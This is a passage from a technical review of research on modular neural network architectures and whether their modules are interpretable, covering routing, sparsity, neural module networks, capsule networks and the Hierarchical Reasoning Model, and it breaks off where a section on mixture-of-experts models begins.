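Both of Béna and Goodman's modules run on every input. A router could make specialisation easier by choosing which module to use. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data with a known ideal division. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a label *c* that says which rule applies. The correct output is

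*y* = *α*ₐ*x*₁ + *β*ₐ*x*₂, with *a* = *c*,

so each rule is a different weighted sum. If one rule is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and another is *x*₁ − 3*x*₂, the numbers 1 and 2 give 4 under the first and −5 under the second. There are as many modules as rules, and in the ideal network each module handles one rule.

Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the numbers and the label.
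- **Modular:** every module receives the numbers and the label, and produces an answer and a confidence score. The output blends the answers in proportion to the scores.
- **Modular with restricted routing:** the scores depend only on the label, so the numbers can't distract the router.
- **Hand-routed:** the researchers assign each rule to its own module.

Given enough capacity, the first three designs can represent any solution the hand-routed one can, including the specialised one, so any shortfall comes from training. The hand-routed networks did best. Modular networks with learned routing did only slightly better than monolithic ones, and they often failed to specialise or to route based on the right information. In one example of what the paper calls collapse, one module never ran and another handled two rules.

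Specialisation improved performance a great deal when there were many rules, but not much when there were few. Failing to specialise therefore hurts performance most in complex tasks, where an analyst would also benefit most from a clean division. A clean division is also likely to become rarer as the number of rules grows. If there were as many modules as rules and each rule were assigned to a module at random, the chance that every rule had its own module would be 50% with two rules, 9% with four and 0.2% with eight. Training does not assign rules at random, but adding rules creates more ways for some of them to end up sharing a module.

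Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, examined what a router (which they call a gate) and its modules learn. Such networks are attractive because an analyst could trace an error either to the gate, for choosing the wrong module, or to the module it chose. They found that gated networks can be interpretable, but that the training methods of the time did not guarantee it. These methods failed to produce good, interpretable divisions even on simple artificial data and small pictures of digits and clothes. Some later language models have experts designed to be monosemantic.

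### A reward for separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, added a reward for modularity to the training objective. They divide the neurons on each side of a layer's weights into clusters and calculate

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

Training then minimises the usual prediction error minus *λC*, where *λ* sets how strongly a high *C* is rewarded. The paper calls the added term the clusterability loss. With *k* clusters of equal size, random weights give a *C* of about 1/*k*, and *C* is 1 if no weights connect different clusters.

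Ordinary training produces little separation by this measure. Golechha and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as trucks and ships, and searched one of its layers for the best division into two clusters. The division they found had a *C* of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. If all weights inside clusters were the same size, and all weights between clusters were also the same size as each other, a *C* of 0.6 would mean that the weights between clusters were 82% as large as those inside.

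In most of their experiments, Golechha and colleagues used four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons as the clusters. Starting instead from clusters found by a search gave no lasting advantage. When trained with the reward, a small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly, and its clusters became completely separate.

The claims about interpretability changed between versions of this work. The workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The later paper concluded that the modules do not bring the expected interpretability benefits.

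The reward separated the weights without making the clusters any more specialised. In the network trained with the reward, one cluster could recognise trucks without the other three, and recognition of trucks collapsed when the researchers switched that cluster off. But when they divided an ordinarily trained network into arbitrary clusters, those also specialised in particular classes.

Language models gave no better results. Golechha and colleagues trained Gemma, a small Google model, further on chemistry questions in several categories. The clusters did not specialise by category, whether or not the training included the reward, and the version trained with it performed worse, although their conclusion states that overall performance did not fall. The reward did reduce duplication in GPT-2. With it, most predictions depended on one or two particular clusters, whereas in the ordinary version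 any of three or four clusters could often do the same job.

The finding that clustered networks have smaller circuits still holds. On CIFAR-10, the circuit for a class had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The reward discourages only 1,024 connections out of 271,424 parameters, so removing them can't by itself explain the difference. Golechha and colleagues used circuit size as a stand-in for interpretability but did not test whether people understood the smaller circuits better. Programmers in the inheritance experiments needed less time when fewer methods were relevant, and a smaller circuit could similarly save an analyst work, but it wouldn't show what any cluster is for.

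In theory, separate clusters also leave fewer directions to search for features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer, each of which could store a feature, grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ignoring constants, a layer of *n* neurons has room for about *e*ⁿ such directions. Splitting the layer into *k* clusters with no connections between them reduces the total to about *k* × *e*ⁿᐟᵏ. Sparse autoencoders might then find features more easily, but the network can also represent fewer of them.

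### Groups of neurons that compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, put pressure on how a network uses its neurons instead of on its weights. They divide a layer into, say, four groups. For each image, the group with the strongest total activation stays on and the others output zero. The added training term is

(average uncertainty about which group handles an image) − (uncertainty about which group handles images overall).

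Training minimises this number. If the network assigns each image to one group with certainty and uses all four groups equally often, the result is 0 − ln 4, or about −1.39. If it assigns all images to the same group with certainty, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. The result is also 0 if it gives the four groups equal probability for every image, since both terms are then ln 4. This part of the training objective contains no information about the image classes, although the ordinary part does.

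On a set of photographs in 100 classes, this network was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. Rossigneux and Haroun then measured how much an image's class reveals about which group responds most strongly, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1.39 (everything). Their method scored 0.65, compared with 0.04 for ordinary training and 0.05 for the clusterability loss. Broadly similar classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

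Ablation results are more mixed. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that handled it most often. They then switched off each group and compared the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes assigned to it with the loss on all other classes.

| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
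| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition produces almost the same difference as ordinary training, even though the link between groups and classes looked many times stronger there. In the third layer, competition produces a clearly larger difference. The clusterability loss also produces large differences, but most classes then belong to only two or three of the groups. Even under competition, switching off a group noticeably harms classes assigned to other groups, presumably because some of their images use it too.

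The groups form a rough hierarchy. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four, eight and sixteen groups and checked whether the finer groups subdivided the coarser ones. Of the pairs of classes that shared a group in the four-group network, 28% also shared one in the eight-group network. Chance would give 14%, and splitting each of the four groups into two equal halves would give about 48%, so the result is a little under halfway from chance to a clean hierarchy.

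The groups could work separately only if the network was trained with just one group active. In a control experiment, all groups stayed on during training. They still became associated with classes, but the network did badly when only the selected group ran, because each group had come to rely on the others. A group may therefore have a recognisable speciality and still be unable to do its job alone, so anyone hoping to study modules in isolation would want a network trained with only one active group.

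The loss of accuracy was small in the larger networks too, at 0.4 percentage points or less. It was greater when the competing groups were in an earlier layer, where features may be too general to divide between groups. These experiments measure whether groups correspond to classes, but they don't explain how a group that handles dogs, for example, recognises them. Rossigneux and Haroun say that routing one to three layers is not enough to claim that they have recovered complete circuits.

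### Noise as a penalty on mixing

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, obtained modules without choosing their boundaries. Their networks have four inputs and four outputs, and each output depends on only one input. A modular network would keep four separate channels, but ordinary training mixes the inputs in early layers and undoes the mixing later, because there are many more ways to mix and unmix the inputs than to keep them separate.

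They added random noise to every neuron during training. Noise of a constant size did not help, but noise that grew with a neuron's activation produced four separate channels. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average error of

Δ*L* = *σ*² Σ *W*²|*h*|^*α*,

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *h* a neuron's activation and *W* one of its outgoing weights, and the sum runs over all such weights. If the noise has a constant size, *α* is 0 and the error depends only on the squared weights. A network can then mix channels without increasing it. With an *α* of 1 or 2, active neurons with large outgoing weights become expensive, which favours neurons that respond to a single input.

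Qian and colleagues explain why separate channels also tolerate noise better. In a mixed network, the second input may reach the first output through two paths whose effects cancel exactly. Noise disturbs the cancellation, so this irrelevant input starts to affect the output. A modular network avoids the problem because no path connects the second input to the first output.

The formula also gives a penalty that researchers can use without adding noise. When the correct function first combined two of the inputs, a network trained with this penalty mixed those two channels only in its first layer. When the function combined two results at the end, the network mixed channels only in its last layer. An analyst could have read the structure of this small task from the network's wiring.

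Stronger noise makes the channels more separate but increases the error on the task. The penalty needs enough data to show which inputs are irrelevant to which outputs, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. The estimate in the paper is proportional to *D* × *m*ᴰ for *D* parts, where *m* is the number of examples needed for one part. If *m* were 5, two parts would take about 50 examples, four parts 2,500 and eight parts more than three million. A system given the division in advance would need only about *m*. The penalty also worked much less well with neurons whose activation levels off as their input grows. The main measurements cover connections, resistance to noise and performance on new inputs, but not how well people can interpret a network whose task they don't already know.

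### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons. The team did not try to define modules, so any modules have to emerge as small circuits.

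The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when all activations outside the circuit were replaced with averages. The circuit's error had to be as low as if it gave the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

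Researchers also interpreted three of the circuits, spending about one researcher-day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, then finds the opening mark and passes on its type.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment could cause the opposite error. Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a description of the parts is a much stronger test than finding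 a small circuit.

However, the three tasks were among the simplest, and knowing the task made the circuits easier to find. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace the bracket circuit without starting from the task. They also found that concepts in more complex tasks were often still spread over several nodes that had other functions.

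Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes it less capable and its circuits smaller, but that a larger model can be more capable and have smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

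They therefore tried training a sparse model to match an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example worked less well. If the method improves, people could use a sparse model to study particular behaviours of a more capable one.

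### Whether the small circuits are the model's own

The strongest criticism concerns the search for circuits. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with children's stories instead of code. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one of the three tasks the advantage was small and some sparse models didn't have it. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she".

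Drori then tried a nonsense task in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Learning the nonsense task would not have helped the model in training, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that normally do other things. This is possible because switching off the rest of the model changes what the remaining parts do. For example, one node responded to female names in the isolated circuit but to male names in the complete model.

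Some circuits also reached the right answer by the wrong method. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", the pronoun that comes next refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that did this. The method fails when both people have the same gender, whereas the complete model was right in 81% of those cases.

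Drori's searches replaced activations with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Given the other evidence against zeros, Gao and colleagues' circuits may be more faithful than Drori's. With averages, Drori's pronoun circuit would also have been much larger, at about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit badly damages the complete model's performance. This shows that its performance depends on those nodes, but not that they play the same roles as in the isolated circuit. The successful predictions about brackets are better evidence for the bracket circuit. As Drori says, the criticism applies to the method of finding circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

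Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested, without using circuits, whether they could describe briefly when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for recognising those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". Then they tested the rule on new text.

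Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 2, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 9, the remaining positions recover 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%. To pass, a rule must score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of all positions.

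In the strictest version of this test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% passed in one from Drori. The figure was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in another small dense model. Sparse training thus made a much larger share of the nonzero weights describable, but most still failed. Even for a weight that passes, the description covers only when it matters, not what it contributes or how it works with the other weights.

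### Adding sparsity after training

Removing weights from a network after ordinary training would take much less compute than training it to divide into modules. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this approach on image-recognition transformers. Removing 70% of the weights raised a measure of how cleanly the networks divide into clusters from 0.27 to 0.54, and removing 90% raised it to 1.03. After further training, accuracy was within a few percentage points of the original with 70% of the weights removed, but about twenty points lower with 90% removed.

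Removing weights did not simplify the circuits for recognising particular classes. In the original network, a circuit contained 15% of the nodes on average. In the main comparisons, circuits in the networks with fewer weights were larger by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, and circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as before. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their networks' decisions equally well, and also tested a network that received the further training but kept all its weights. Further training alone made the circuits slightly larger, and removing weights made them larger still.

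The circuits did look simpler when measured in weights instead of nodes, with about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But Zhang found that they used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. The same concern applies to the OpenAI result, because Gao and colleagues count connections, and nodes in a sparse model have fewer connections by design. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models, so the advantage probably doesn't come entirely from counting connections. Drori's result may differ from Zhang's because of when the zeros appear, since a network that is sparse during training can arrange its computation around them. But the two studies also used different kinds of model and task, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

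*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of a trained network as combinations of sparse factors, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. According to Zhang, this produces smaller circuits even when they have to match the original network equally well.

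## Case studies of networks whose modules have assigned roles

Some researchers give every module of a network a name and a job before training, such as "find", "count" or "planner". A trained module may not do the job it is named for, as with the "script identifier" in the first section, even though the names make the design look as readable as a program.

### A program made of learned modules

A neural module network uses a parser to translate a question into a short program, then runs it. Every function in the program is a learned module. For example, the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) counts the black dogs in a picture. *Find* should mark all the dogs, *filter* should keep only the black ones, and *count* should return how many are left. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network compares this number with the result of count(find[dogs]).

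For several years, researchers judged such modules mainly by looking at a few examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured whether each module does its own job, a property they call module-wise faithfulness. Their image networks take two pictures and a sentence and predict whether the sentence is true of the pictures. An object detector first draws boxes around possible objects. Modules such as *find* and *filter* then output a probability for every box, so a person can see which boxes each module selected.

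The researchers supplied the correct programs so that parsing errors would not lower the modules' scores. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The score, F1, combines the share of a module's selections that are correct with the share of the correct boxes that it selects. If a picture contains two dogs and *find* selects one of them and nothing else, these shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector sometimes offers no suitable box.

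The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, it correctly rejected "All the dogs are black" even though *find* had missed a dog. *Find* was doing part of *filter*'s job. Anyone using the program to explain this answer would have been wrong about what the network had found in the picture.

### How one module absorbs the work of others

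Much of the problem came from the design of *count*. In the basic network, *count* uses a small neural network to process the probabilities from *filter* and a detailed description of each box. The descriptions come from a transformer that has already combined information from all the boxes and the whole sentence, so *count* has enough information to identify black dogs itself. If it does, the final answer can be right whatever *find* and *filter* select, and training does little to improve their selections.

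Subramanian and colleagues compared this with a version of *count* that only adds up the probabilities. Suppose there are three black dogs and *filter* gives their boxes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The sum is 1.9 instead of 3, and the error can shrink only if the probabilities change. Over many pictures, the totals are right only if *filter* gives high probabilities to black dogs and low ones to everything else. But plain addition counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. A third version, with fewer than 300 learned parameters, corrects for both errors and still can't access the descriptions.

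The word representations also gave modules information meant for other modules. In "red car", *find* should locate cars and leave the colour to *filter*. But a language model's representation of a word depends on its neighbours, so the representation of "car" may already include "red". In one example, *find* marked none of the llamas in a picture, probably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. To prevent this, the researchers hid the rest of the sentence from each module. They also trained *find* and *filter* on a different set of pictures for which the correct boxes were known.

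| Version of the network | Sentences judged correctly | All modules (F1) | *Find* | *Filter* | *Relocate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Count* with access to descriptions | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| *Count* by addition | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| *Count* with corrections | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
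| The same, with extra training instead | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Highest possible score | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Together the remedies raised the score from 0.11 to 0.47 and reduced accuracy by a modest 2.5 percentage points, about an eighth of the network's original margin over the 50% expected from guessing. The modules were still far from reliable. *Relocate*, which moves from one object to a related one, did worse than before. *Find* scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, so its label fits common objects much better than rare ones.

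A second set of networks answered questions about written passages, and the researchers annotated 215 of these questions. The measure here is

*I* = −Σ log(probability that the module gives to a correct passage),

summed over all the correct passages, so lower is better. Training some modules directly on their intermediate outputs improved the average from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answers got slightly better too. The remaining 6.5 is hard to interpret. A module has to divide a total probability of 1 among the passages it selects, so if there are four correct ones, even a perfect module scores 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5.

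Leaving out a module can harm faithfulness as much as making one too powerful. If the network has no module for finding the largest number, the program for "the longest touchdown" shrinks to find[touchdown], and *find* has to select the longest one by itself. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the faithfulness score was 8.4 (lower is better). In networks that had to learn their programs without examples, adding an overly powerful module, which reads the answer straight from the passage, raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5.

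Networks with more faithful modules did not consistently cope better with new combinations of them. On pictures, the least faithful network tended to do best on new kinds of program. On text, networks trained on questions about maximums were tested on questions about minimums, and training the modules directly raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

These scores measure whether a module's output matches what people expect, but not whether later modules use it. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, such as the swaps described earlier. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a related test for language models that fill in a structure, such as a marking rubric, before giving a decision. The researchers correct or alter the rubric, work out which decision should follow from it, and check whether the model's decision changes to match.

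Training modules on their intermediate outputs requires someone to know what those outputs should be. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) describes networks in which each module at first often receives the correct output of the module before it, and later increasingly receives that module's actual output. However, the correct outputs are not available for every module. Some researchers also still assume that named modules make a network interpretable. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (2025) presents a network with one module for each stage of chip manufacturing, and describes the network as more interpretable because its modules match the physical stages.

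### Sentence trees that do not match grammar

In a neural module network, people decide what the modules are and a parser arranges them. Other networks have to learn the hierarchy. In latent tree learning, for example, a network processes a sentence by repeatedly merging two neighbouring words or phrases until a single phrase is left. The order of the merges forms a tree. The sentence's grammatical structure is an obvious candidate for the right tree, because it affects what the sentence means. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the man has the telescope if "the man" and "with the telescope" form a unit, and otherwise I used it to see him.

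Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, trained such networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, without showing them any correct trees. The better of the two designs was right 69.5% of the time, slightly more often than a network that used trees from a conventional parser (68.2%). But its trees agreed with expert grammar at roughly the level of chance, and they varied dramatically between training runs with different random starts. The trees showed a few regularities, such as a tendency to be shallow and a fairly systematic treatment of negation.

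A comparison with random trees suggests why. A network that merged words in a random order was right 68.0% of the time, almost as often as the one that used the parser's trees. All these networks had a component that read each word together with its neighbours before any merging. Without it, the network with the parser's trees scored 1.4 points higher than the one with random trees. This resembles the problem with *count*. When another part of the network can perform the same task, training does little to make the part that people want to read perform it.

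The trees are faithful in that the network merges words in the order they show. An analyst can see from them how the computation is arranged, but not why it is arranged that way or what each intermediate phrase contributes.

### Capsules without parts and wholes

Capsule networks apply a similar idea to pictures. A capsule is a group of neurons meant to represent one object or part of an object. Their activations form a vector whose length should give the probability that the object is present and whose direction should describe its position, size and orientation. Capsules for parts, such as an eye, should send their output to capsules for wholes, such as a face. A routing procedure sets the strength of these links separately for each picture, and the strong links should form a tree of parts and wholes.

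The original capsule network did very well on simple pictures in 2017, and many variants followed. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 architectures and found no sign of the expected trees. In one design with 16 capsules per intermediate layer, the networks recognised 99.2% of shifted and distorted digits. Yet in two of those layers, a typical capsule had the equivalent of fewer than two destinations, whatever the picture showed. Because these links hardly changed between pictures, they couldn't describe what was in each one. About half of the capsules in the third layer had stopped working, which Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute to a training signal that becomes too weak to reach them.

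Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested what a capsule's length means. If it shows only whether an object is present, rotating or stretching the picture should leave it unchanged. Instead, the lengths changed more as the distortion grew. The links between capsules varied more in the last routing layer, which they attribute to that layer's closeness to the training objective. Each final capsule is assigned a digit and directly trained to detect it, whereas the lower capsules, which were supposed to represent parts, have no such direct training signal.

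### A "planner" and a "worker"

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 27-million-parameter network, HRM, with a high-level module for "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level module for "rapid, detailed computations". The design is modelled on the way some brain regions work more slowly than others.

Each module has a state, a large set of numbers that it updates repeatedly. If *x* is the puzzle, *z*ʟ the low-level state and *z*ʜ the high-level state, one cycle is

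*z*ʟ ← *f*ʟ(*z*ʟ, *z*ʜ, *x*), several times, and then *z*ʜ ← *f*ʜ(*z*ʜ, *z*ʟ), once.

After a few cycles, the model produces its answer from the high-level state alone. It can then repeat the whole process from where it stopped, up to 16 times in the main experiments. This repetition is the outer refinement loop. The two modules have the same architecture, and the training objective rewards correct answers and good decisions about when to stop, without referring to plans.

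Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. (The organisation that runs the benchmark gives the claim as 41%.) They also offered some evidence about the modules' roles. They measured in how many directions each state varies across 100 Sudoku puzzles, with the participation ratio

PR = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²,

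where each *λ* is the amount of variation in one direction. If ten directions vary equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is 10. In the trained model it was 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level one, whereas in an untrained model both were close to 41. Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse brain, where activity in higher regions also varies in more directions. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

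The two states clearly became different during training, but this has a simpler explanation than planning. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) points out that training penalises only the answer read from the high-level state. This pushes that state to represent the current solution and leaves the low-level state free to serve as a scratchpad. Across 100 different puzzles, a state that holds the solution would probably vary in many directions even if it never contained a plan.

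### Where the performance comes from

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The organisers called the 32% impressive for such a small model. They then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, changing nothing else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although it used less computation and nobody had tuned it for the task.

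The outer loop mattered far more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level module and doubled the number of layers in the low-level one. The resulting model performed about as well as the original and trained in less than half the time. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept HRM's two states but used one small network to update both. This version solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 82.4% when each state had its own network and 55% for HRM. Accuracy fell to 71.9% with one state and 77.6% with seven. Having two states therefore seemed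 to help, even though using a separate network for each did not.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use a single state in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, and only the slow parts produce the answer. Their model solved 3.8 percentage points more of the hard Sudokus than their own version of Jolicoeur-Martineau's model. They argue that the delay between fast computation and the answer helped the earlier designs by keeping the network from memorising its training puzzles. If they are right, the slow module in those designs would be useful even if it did no planning.

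All these experiments test what makes the model perform well, not whether people can interpret its modules. A model might perform just as well after its modules are merged, but that wouldn't show that they had no distinct roles when they were separate. A module could also be essential to performance and still be impossible to interpret. To find out what HRM's high-level module does, researchers have to examine that module in HRM itself.

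### Reading the two states

Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded the model's high-level and low-level states while it worked on a Sudoku. Only the high-level state corresponded to a filled-in grid. She therefore renamed the states "current answer" and "latent reasoning", respectively, and concluded that the idea of a hierarchy was unnecessary.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the roles by intervening in HRM. In the Sudoku model, freezing the high-level state after an early step reduced the share of correct cells by about nine percentage points, whereas freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. When they inserted the high-level state from another puzzle, the output moved towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the digits given at the start. This supports the label "current answer". They also set states to zero, but those results are harder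 to trust because zeroing the high-level state at the last step alone did more damage than zeroing it at every step (26 points against 19).

In the model trained on mazes, the modules had different roles from those in the Sudoku model. From the fourth step onwards, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final step, when the model reads out its answer. The model therefore stored the unfinished path mainly in the low-level state, which was supposed to be the scratchpad. The two models have the same architecture and module names, but an analyst who assumed that the roles were also the same would misunderstand how one of them works.

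Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed the activations for a single cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. In both HRM and Jolicoeur-Martineau's model, on all three kinds of puzzle, changes within the high-level state stayed at least as close to their source as changes within the low-level state. In her maze model, 58% of the change stayed within one cell along the path for the high-level state, compared with 3%, about the chance level, for the low-level state. These results conflict with another common reading of the labels, in which the high-level module handles the whole puzzle and the low-level module handles details. The high-level state can still spread information widely over several cycles, so whether it appears local or global depends on how many cycles are measured.

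Rodrigues and Kang also used probes to detect whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule. The probes were about 88% accurate and worked equally well on both states, but removing the directions they found did no more harm than removing random directions. Rodrigues and Kang then trained sparse autoencoders and switched off the 50 features with the strongest activations. This reduced the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features, a difference well within chance. Strong activation may be a poor guide to importance, and another way of ranking features might work better. So far, the boundary between the modules lets researchers swap and compare two large states, but they have no readable account of what happens inside either.

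Rodrigues and Kang regard the division of HRM's state as an advantage of the hierarchy. In their tests, a transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM but had no such division to study. The advantage is limited, because although the division helped them ask better questions, the answers they would have inferred from the labels were wrong.

### Refinement or guessing

It is also unclear what the repeated passes accomplish. Wang and colleagues decoded intermediate answers and thought that the model's approach to Sudoku resembled a search that backs up at dead ends. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed individual puzzles and found instead that the error typically stayed at about the same level for many passes and then suddenly dropped to zero. In other cases, the model settled on a wrong answer and never left it. These wrong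 answers often broke few rules, so small changes would have made them look worse before they got better.

Ren and Liu also gave the model Sudokus that were almost complete. It sometimes failed with a single empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. They conclude that the model guesses an answer and stays with the first stable one it reaches. This implies that more guesses should help, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 96.9% when they relabelled the digits to create equivalent puzzles, combined ten saved versions of the model and added easier puzzles to the training data.

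Rodrigues and Kang nevertheless describe HRM as refining its answer step by step, because the average number of wrong cells falls steadily. The two findings are compatible, because if sixteen puzzles each go from wrong to right at a different pass, the average error falls steadily though none improves gradually. The average therefore can't show whether the model refines or guesses, and the results on individual puzzles support Ren and Liu's description. "Guessing" may still be too strong a word for the failures on easy puzzles, because they disappeared once the training data included such puzzles.

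Ren and Liu treated each pass as a single step and ignored the division into two modules, because earlier work had found that the division contributed little to performance. They explained how the model fails without referring to a planner or a worker. Researchers still use such labels, however. *Mimir* (2026) presents a language model based on a text version of HRM, with one module for "fast, low-level" and one for "slower, high-level reasoning". The model has 1.38 billion parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, and is about fifty times as large as the puzzle models. Because of this difference in size, and because the puzzle models' modules exchanged roles between Sudoku and mazes, researchers would have to repeat the swaps on Mimir to learn what its two modules do.

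## Observation of experts in large language models

Designers named the modules described in the previous section before training them. The experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model also have fixed boundaries, but they are only numbered, so researchers must study the trained model to find out what each expert does. The design is now standard, and Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked language models with a published architecture all used it.

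### How an MoE layer works

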